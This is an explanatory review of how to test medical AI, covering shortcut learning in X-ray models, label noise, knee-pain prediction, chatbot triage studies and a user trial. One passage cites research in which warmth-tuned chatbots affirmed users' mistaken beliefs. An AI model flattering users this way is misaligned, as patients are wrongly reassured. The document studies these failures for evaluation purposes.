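Testing for the shortcut requires knowing which X-rays contain drains, which the original datasets do not record. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) adds the missing labels using a separately trained drain detector, and acknowledges that the detector's errors might introduce noise. Another check is to hide the relevant part of the image and see whether the model still gets the answer right. *Mask of Truth* reports strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays using this method. The same comparison of scores found none in photographs used to detect glaucoma, where a shortcut could be harder to see.

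Testing a model at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work there too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models whose training X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from separate collections, so the models could use any difference between the collections as a clue. The researchers warned that the same shortcuts may appear in outside data, in which case a model that relies on them will still pass the test.

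### Language-model labellers in 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time but differed in nearly 16,000 cases. Radiologists who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases, and in 91 of 99 cases about enlarged lymph nodes, the abnormality for which the two sets of labels matched least often.

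A current model can find many mistakes in older labels, although it was wrong in about a quarter of the general disagreements. The study compared labels with reports, so it can't show how often the reports left out something on the scan. A model that reads reports more accurately would still miss whatever they left out.

These labellers can also cover more findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a language model to label reports for 76 types of abnormality, compared with 13 for a similar earlier tool, and then trained a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model was used to judge AI-written X-ray reports by comparing the labels it extracted from each one with those from the radiologist's report. If such a labeller overlooks a finding in the radiologist's report, an AI report that omits the finding will appear to match.

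Many evaluations still use the old labels. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the test cases included 432 ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax", and two of the four models shown did not detect a pneumothorax in any of them. Some of those labels are surely wrong, but far too few to explain a score of zero. The old labels can still reveal a gross failure like this one, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a tool detects 85% or 90% of cases.

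### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and labelling software misses 200 of them. The effect on a tool trained with these labels depends on which 200 the software misses.

If typing errors in the reports cause the misses, the 200 X-rays look much like the other 800, because such errors are random. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of collapse, so with enough examples the tool can learn the right pattern and, at best, flag all 1,000.

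Now suppose radiologists describe small collapses in words that are missing from the software's list, so the software misses all 200 small ones. Because this error is systematic, the tool learns that a small collapse is normal and flags only the 800 larger ones. The table compares the two tools, assuming that neither flags a healthy lung and that the test X-rays have the same mix of cases and labelling errors.

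| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs the tool flags | 1,000 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Sensitivity against the software's labels | 100% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value against the software's labels | 80% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 80% |

The worse tool gets the perfect score, while the better one seems to raise 200 false alarms, all of which are real collapses that the labelling software missed. Adding more test X-rays would not help, because the same software would mislabel the small collapses among them. Someone has to check the images or use another reference standard to discover the error. The CheXpert team did this for its final test, in which five radiologists agreed on the labels for 500 studies.

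Random errors are less dangerous, but they can badly distort a test. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases in which a language model supplied the reference labels. If a disease affects 10% of patients and the labeller has 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it labels all 1,000 true cases correctly but also labels 900 patients without the disease as having it. A perfect diagnostic tool flags only the 1,000 true cases, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a specificity of 95%, but at 95% the figure would be 69%.

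Labelling errors can make a tool look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the tool and the labeller make mistakes on the same patients. Chavoshi and colleagues considered a tool with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a labeller with 90% for both, and a disease that affects 30% of patients. By their formula, the tool's measured sensitivity could be as low as 62% if the two err on different patients, and as high as 91% if they err on the same ones. (The paper's figure gives 81.6% for the upper limit, which does not follow from the formula.) To interpret a test of the tool, a buyer therefore needs to know both the labeller's overall accuracy and whether its errors fall on the same patients as the tool's.

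### Training on patients' pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The difference might come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure. Researchers can't use a model trained on radiologists' grades to tell which explanation is right, because the model learns to reproduce the grades, including their omissions.

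In 2021, Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how much pain patients reported. According to National Academies slides on the study, any hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays with patients' pain scores are much harder to find. The team used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that collected X-rays and pain scores from people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They developed the model with data from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean worse pain.

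Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the model's prediction reduced it by 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%), to 6.1 points. The prediction also accounted for more of the gaps between income groups (32%, against the grade's 16%) and between education groups (30%, against 8%). Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the standard grade doesn't capture. In a simulation, using the model's score instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%.

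The model still predicts an individual's pain poorly. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. A low prediction is therefore no reason to doubt a patient who reports severe pain. Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features of the knee the model used, and they did not test whether using the model would improve patients' treatment.

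*An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) describes a later model, built on the same data, that accounted for 14% of the variation. It identified 404 of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But at a slightly different pain threshold, and across all grades, it also wrongly flagged 39% of the knees below that threshold. Because both studies used the same group of patients, the second does not independently confirm the first.

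Hill and his colleague Schilling then showed how easily such X-rays can mislead. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, their models "predicted" from knee X-rays in the Osteoarthritis Initiative whether people avoided beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (AUC 0.63). The models used clues such as equipment differences and clinic markers, and when the researchers removed some clues, the models used others.

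This weakens the argument that if a model can predict pain from an image of the knee, the pain must come from the knee. The model might have recognised the clinic or the patient's race and learned that certain groups report more pain. Pierson and colleagues anticipated this. When they trained the model at four of the five clinics and tested it at the fifth, it still accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade. It also predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among other patients.

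They also trained a version without any Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on diverse groups of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The researchers attributed this to the benefit of diverse training data, but the model may also have partly learned to recognise race. The evidence that the standard grade misses real causes of pain is good, but the 43% figure may overstate how much it misses. Testing on a different group of patients would help settle this.

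### What a buyer should ask about the labels

A buyer should first ask who or what labelled the test data, and whether they looked at the images or only the reports. "Radiologist-labelled" can mean that five radiologists examined each X-ray or that software extracted keywords from one radiologist's report. If software proposed the labels and people corrected them, the buyer should ask how many labels those people changed and whether they labelled some cases without seeing the software's answer. The buyer should also ask for separate results on patients whom a shortcut would affect, such as those with a collapsed lung but no drain.

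The supplier should be able to report how often the labellers disagreed on each finding before they discussed their answers. An average over all findings can hide the vague ones. If a tool agrees with the final labels more often than the doctors agreed with one another, there may be a good explanation, such as a large panel whose combined answer is more reliable than any one doctor's. But the tool may also have learned one labeller's habits, or the supplier may have removed the difficult cases.

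The buyer needs a count of excluded patients, with the reason for each exclusion. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used software to label chest drains and kept only the X-rays on which the software was most confident. This is reasonable in an experiment on shortcuts, but a product tested this way would look better than it is. The count should include even small exclusions. Yamagishi disclosed that Microsoft's content-safety filter had blocked 12 of 24,446 reports, so readers can see that the loss was too small to affect the overall results. The number of patients matters more than the number of images. In ChestX-ray14, 84% of the images come from the 13,302 patients who had more than one X-ray, and no patient should appear in both the training and the test data.

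## Testing whether a tool misses emergencies

A triage test measures how often a tool under-triages, meaning that it recommends less urgent care than doctors have already judged a case to need. The best-known recent test found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but this figure was based on only two scenarios. When other researchers put the same cases to six other models, the rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on how they asked the question and scored the answer.

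### Building the test

Most testers use vignettes, or written patient cases. These put no patient at risk, and the tester can change one detail while keeping the rest the same. A set should include obvious emergencies, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, and emergencies that a patient could mistake for something minor. It also needs minor complaints, to identify a tool that avoids missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital. A tester can raise or lower the miss rate by adding harder or easier emergencies.

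Doctors should set the correct urgency without seeing the tool's answers. How well they agree depends partly on the materials they are given. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report almost perfect agreement between three physicians, with a kappa of 0.90. The three belonged to the study team, worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians choose a single level for each psychiatric case from a summary, and kappa was 0.50. Psychiatric urgency may be harder to judge, but the difference in method probably explains part of the gap.

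Vignettes written by doctors are usually tidier than what patients type. A tester can rewrite them in a patient's words, but this can accidentally change the urgency. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 60 vignettes without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and judged that eight had changed the urgency or the content, so the team replaced those eight.

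The tester must also decide whether to ask the tool for a letter on a fixed urgency scale or accept an ordinary reply. A letter is easy to score, but few patients would ask for one. Someone has to match an ordinary reply to a level on the scale, and "get seen today, and go to hospital if it gets worse" fits neither level if the scale jumps from "within 24–48 hours" to "now".

A test also needs many unrelated emergencies. Suppose a tool misses a share *m* of all emergencies. Its chance of catching all *n* emergencies in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So a tool with a perfect score on 60 emergencies could still miss as many as 5% of all emergencies, and a perfect score on about 300 would lower that limit to 1%. Repeating a case with a different age or sex doesn't count as another emergency.

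### Scoring by the size of the error

Telling a person with meningitis to rest at home is worse than telling them to see a doctor tomorrow, although both are under-triage. A single sensitivity figure may not show this difference, depending on what the tester counts as a miss.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tests models on 200 invented cases of feverish illness, written using statistics from 1,200 real visits. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which has a clinical AI platform in Nigerian primary care. For each case, a model had to choose between treating the patient at the health centre, referring them that day and referring them immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, never recommended treating any of the 100 emergencies at the centre, so its sensitivity was 100% on the benchmark's original safety measure. But it recommended immediate referral for only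 23 of them and same-day referral for the other 77. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama 3.3 70B recommended immediate referral for all 100.

A tester can take account of the size of each error by giving it a cost. Gabriel and Olawuyi proposed these weights for a health centre with moderate resources:

| Correct level | Tool says treat here | Tool says refer today | Tool says refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
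| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

To get the average weighted error, the tester multiplies the number of each kind of error by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of patients. Of the 60 patients who needed referral that day, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 51 immediately and kept 4 at the centre, which adds 51 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 122 to its total. It also over-referred 19 of the 40 mildest cases, each with a weight of 1 to 3. Its average over the 200 patients is between 0.71 and 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 3.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

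The paper's averages for the first two models are about twice what these weights give, and they rank the two models in the opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shows none of the failure patterns that Gabriel and Olawuyi define, although they claim that all three models show at least one.

Average cost also depends on the mix of cases. Half the cases in this test were emergencies, far more than a health centre would normally see. If 2% of patients had an emergency, 18% needed referral that day and 80% could stay at the centre, Llama 3.1 8B would have the lowest average cost of the three, at 0.60 to 0.68, because it rarely over-refers mild cases. Yet it delays 77% of emergencies. A buyer should therefore set a minimum sensitivity for emergencies first, and use average cost only to compare the tools that reach it.

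### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied four details in each of the 60 versions: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the prompt mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, and whether it included an obstacle to getting care. The 16 combinations of these details produced 960 prompts.

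Five team members entered the prompts into ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, starting two days after OpenAI announced it. They logged the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini. In each prompt, they asked for a short explanation, one of four urgency levels and a confidence score. They also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. The team tried no other wording.

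Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, with these results:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Test results and examination findings helped most with the mildest cases. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases without this information and 34% with it.

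The other half were borderline cases in which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these cases fell below the lower level. But the cases included suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, for which the physicians accepted either "within 24–48 hours" or "now". A stricter panel might have called some of these emergencies and counted any 24–48-hour answers as misses, so the test could have understated under-triage as well as overstated it.

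### How two scenarios produced the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, which were two versions each of two scenarios:

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
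| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which can mean that a patient is tiring and no longer breathing well enough. At least one of ChatGPT Health's explanations included this warning sign, but its explanations repeatedly described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

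Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In some of the missed cases, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but did not treat it as an emergency.

All 33 responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* wrongly reported that the tool suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment, though it later reported the tool's advice correctly. A delay of one or two days could still be fatal in either condition.

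One of the journal's referees objected that the study's main claim rested on only four vignettes. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 responses from ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the emergency department.

Combining both sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. The referee commented that the combined results make the model look better than the paper first suggested. But 17% doesn't generalize any better than 52%, because the team chose how many emergencies of each kind to include. A perfect score on four conditions also proves little about other textbook emergencies. Even if the four were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 53%.

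In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said that the tool handled textbook emergencies well but struggled in more complicated cases that involved an "element of time". This explanation fits the asthma results, but ChatGPT Health got ketoacidosis right every time when it had only the symptoms and history. Testing the explanation would require more scenarios.

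The same referee pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the advice, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests. Treating the 64 emergency responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 63%, which is much too narrow for a claim about emergencies in general. The study does show that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with this prompt, nearly always under-triaged one worsening asthma attack, which is a serious fault in a tool for the public even if such faults are rare.

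### Reassurance from family or friends

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual advice in 32 of 240 responses when the case description included a remark playing down the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is much larger than the fourfold increase in the rate because the statistical model compares answers to the same case. No other variation in the cases, including the patient's race and gender, had a statistically significant effect.

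The remark did not clearly make the advice less cautious. Of the 40 changes, 21 lowered the urgency and 19 raised it. In the vignettes where the only correct advice was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or where it was to go to the emergency department, under-triage was no more common with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112). There is therefore stronger evidence that reassuring remarks make ChatGPT Health inconsistent than that they lead it to give false reassurance.

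Claude Opus 4.6 was much more susceptible to the remark. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave it and GPT-5.2 the original prompts for the two emergencies, without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 32 prompts. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for all 8 prompts without the remark but only 1 of 8 with it. For asthma, it did so for 5 of 8 without the remark and 2 of 8 with it. They ran each prompt only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for ketoacidosis. A test should therefore include such remarks in clear emergencies as well as borderline cases.

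### Inconsistent suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one of the original scenarios, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. After a referee asked for more cases, the team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without normal test results. Across these 14 vignettes, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and it never appeared for 10 of the vignettes.

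Nadkarni told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were inconsistent. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when patients had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 when the team classed their thoughts as active but without a method. All 23 came from a single scenario, which the team labelled "passive suicidal ideation" in its table but counted as active. Test results had no consistent effect, and in that scenario the banner appeared more often when they were included.

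The banner is separate from the triage advice, which understated the urgency in only 1 of 64 responses to psychiatric cases with a single correct triage level. But a missing banner is still a serious failure, because a person in crisis may need to talk to someone immediately. A tester should therefore check both the advice and any emergency message the product is supposed to display.

### Confidence scores as a warning

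If a tool's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong, a service could pass low-confidence cases to a nurse. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Given the spread of scores that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported, confidence would separate correct from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing. Among different answers to the same vignette, they found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy.

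In the psychiatric study, Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly reported that 96% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots missed.

Asking a question several times and looking for disagreement may not do much to reveal errors. In the asthma vignette without test results, ChatGPT Health gave the same wrong urgency level in 15 of 16 variations. It is safer to add written rules that do not depend on the model's confidence. For example, a rule could send people to a clinician if their asthma attack continues after repeated inhaler use.

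### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This criticism of the design is fair, because the study's prompt forbade questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform better in real use than in their test, because their vignettes were clear and complete while real patients leave things out. This is persuasive for a single message, but in a conversation a chatbot can ask for whatever is missing. The team also had no data from real use. We can't tell from either argument how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice.

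### Repeating the test with other models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used the basic version of each vignette, which had no reassuring remark or obstacle to care, and changed the form of the question and answer.

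| Question | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style message | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The emergency column covers the same four vignettes as the 52% figure. Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while the highest rate of under-triage for emergencies was three times the lowest.

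With the original prompt, all the misses were in the asthma vignette without test results. Comparing the 17% directly with Mount Sinai's 52% would be misleading, because the 52% includes all 16 variations. On the basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency in four.

Two language models judged the free-text replies, and they assigned every reply they scored as a missed emergency to the "24–48 hours" level. Many of these replies recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the replies typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department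 every time.

The scoring therefore probably explains much of the 50%, but the experiment can't show how much. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. The safety of conditional advice also depends on the patient having a meter and following the instructions, and neither score measures that risk.

A physician on the team considered the two free-text replies sampled from these emergency vignettes safe and agreed that care within 24–48 hours was appropriate. The physician also questioned whether the asthma case had to be an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues had removed the test results from one version but kept the same correct answer, although the results were part of the evidence for it. This weakens the label, but one physician's view of a few replies isn't enough to overturn it. In every format, most of the models' answers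 under-triaged the asthma case, so either the models make the same mistake or the label is too strict.

The current version of the paper is more cautious than its first three. Those versions reported only an earlier experiment, in which models did better with patient-style messages, and concluded that the test's format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. In one asthma case from that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it answered by letter and in all 25 when it answered in free text. In the later experiment on the original vignettes, models instead missed more emergencies in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance does not hold in general.

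Background instructions can also change the result. In a single run, the researchers added a long instruction to triage like an experienced clinician and asked for one of four named levels. Compared with answering the same messages with a letter, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 87% to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82% to 67%. A buyer should test the finished product with the instructions its users will get, and report results for both letter and free-text answers.

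### Psychiatric emergencies across 15 chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues used many more emergencies. They chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as psychosis with self-neglect, and had GPT-5.4 write a case at each of four levels of urgency. A psychiatrist checked all 112 cases. Another model then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them.

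The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.8% to 15.9%) because it accounts for the repeated use of related cases. With the clinicians' ratings as the reference standard instead, the rate was 8.1%. Ordinary users may get worse results, because the test messages contained every fact needed for the decision, with a median length of 564 words, and the chatbots had instructions that defined the four levels.

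As in the Mount Sinai study, the chatbots rated every missed emergency one level too low, as "24–48 hours". They often described a severe decline but justified the lower rating by the absence of a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health had similarly cited the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences. A good test set should therefore include emergencies that lack the best-known danger sign.

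Of 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as too urgent. The chatbots chose the right level of urgency for only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week.

The newest models in this study, from early 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions were not consistently safer. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall accuracy rose by 25 points, but sensitivity for emergencies fell by 3.6 points. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, accuracy fell by 5.4 points, while emergency sensitivity rose by 7.1 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance because each model was tested on so few emergencies. But a developer can't assume that an upgrade has improved triage, and needs to repeat the emergency test each time the model changes.

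### Cases that unfold in stages

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information before giving advice. They rewrote 500 cases from medical conversations and consultations so that the patient's information arrived in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Eleven models replied in free text, and GPT-5.5 sorted their replies into these four groups.

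Macro-F1 ranged from 31% to 50% without instructions. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action helped ten of the eleven models and raised the range to 47–63%. But when the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only about a third of the time, even with the instruction. This weakens the argument that follow-up questions will make chatbots safer, because the questions help only if the chatbot asks them before it gives advice.

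The researchers give an example from May 2026, in which a user told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy. It replied with self-care advice, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and finally its questions, which a dizzy person might never reach.

These results can't be compared directly with those from the Mount Sinai study because Hua and colleagues put same-day care and emergency care in one group. A reply that counted as a miss on the Mount Sinai scale could be correct on theirs. Their benchmark also can't distinguish a model that tells someone with a stroke to call an ambulance from one that tells them to see a doctor that afternoon. A public-health doctoral student screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement, which is a weaker reference standard than review by a panel of experienced doctors.

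### Cases from emergency department records

Real records supply more varied cases than a team of doctors could write. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built a program that generates simulated triage conversations from 4,041 cases in a public collection of emergency department records. One language model plays the triage clinician and starts with what was known when the patient arrived. Another plays the patient and may reveal only facts from that patient's record, such as when the symptoms began. Software checks each answer against the record and keeps out anything staff learned later in the visit.

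Zhu and colleagues found that how well models gathered information did not consistently match how well they used it. A tester should therefore score the two separately, to find out whether a missed emergency resulted from a question the model never asked or from a poor decision based on the right facts.

The reference standard is the urgency that hospital staff recorded at the time, which may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Sax and others of more than five million emergency department visits, in which staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. The 3.3% is not comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, which is a share of emergencies rather than of all visits. As in surveillance, hospital records also leave out anyone who had an emergency and stayed at home.

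## Testing the advice with the people who will use it

A tool can do well on cases written by doctors and still wrongly reassure the people who use it. Doctors include the details that matter, but patients have to know which details to mention, understand the reply and act on it. To find out how often this goes wrong, testers have to give the tool to ordinary people and record what they decide to do.

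### How users come to be wrongly reassured

A user may leave out the decisive detail. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary woman of 41 who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase and peaked within seconds, a pattern that suggests bleeding around the brain. The tool recommends routine follow-up without asking how the headache began.

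Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a doctor who knew so little would become more cautious, while a language model often does not. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models were given anything from the full history to as little as a fifth of it. The models' answers indicated that a decision was not yet possible in 5.2% of cases with the full history, and in only 13.8% with a fifth of it. The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment, and several of its authors work for the company Atman Labs.

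A user may also suggest a harmless explanation, such as stress, and a chatbot tuned to be warm and agreeable may agree. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which such tuning made models more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded distressed.

Even a correct reply can mislead a patient. In the vignette tests, some replies recommended same-day care, or going straight to the emergency department if a certain condition was met, and a patient might forget the condition. Another might stop reading at the first comforting sentence, especially when a reply opens with self-care advice and puts the warnings further down. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but trial transcripts show people passing over correct suggestions.

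### The Bean trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors had prepared ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

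The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS site. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses, with no more than two from any participant.

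The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

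The fall from an average of 94.9% to under 34.5% is the trial's best-known result, but it only measures whether models and participants named a relevant condition. It may exaggerate the gap, because one relevant condition was enough to score, so a model that listed many conditions had a better chance than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average.

The choice of care matters more for false reassurance, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the trial, describes the model's own triage advice as accurate. That overstates the performance of models that chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time.

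Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Those who used GPT-4o gave slightly more urgent answers than the control group, but Bean and colleagues did not count the difference as significant. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that these chatbots made people more complacent or more cautious than a web search would have.

### Where the right answer got lost

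On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations. So roughly 26 of the 60 percentage points between the models' score and the participants' were lost because the model didn't mention a relevant condition, and the other 34 or so because participants didn't name one that it had mentioned.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so participants had reason to find it difficult to choose among them. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

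Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the possible answers. Participants could sometimes correct a model's mistake. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to the right conclusion.

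Two people given the brain-haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency, but GPT-4o may have been responding to this clue, which was the most important one. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, because the other symptoms can indicate meningitis and needed urgent attention even without a sudden onset.

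The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient has more reason to concentrate and can answer questions about pain that a scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or confused. The control group could use the NHS website, so the chatbots might compare better in a country without such a free and trusted source.

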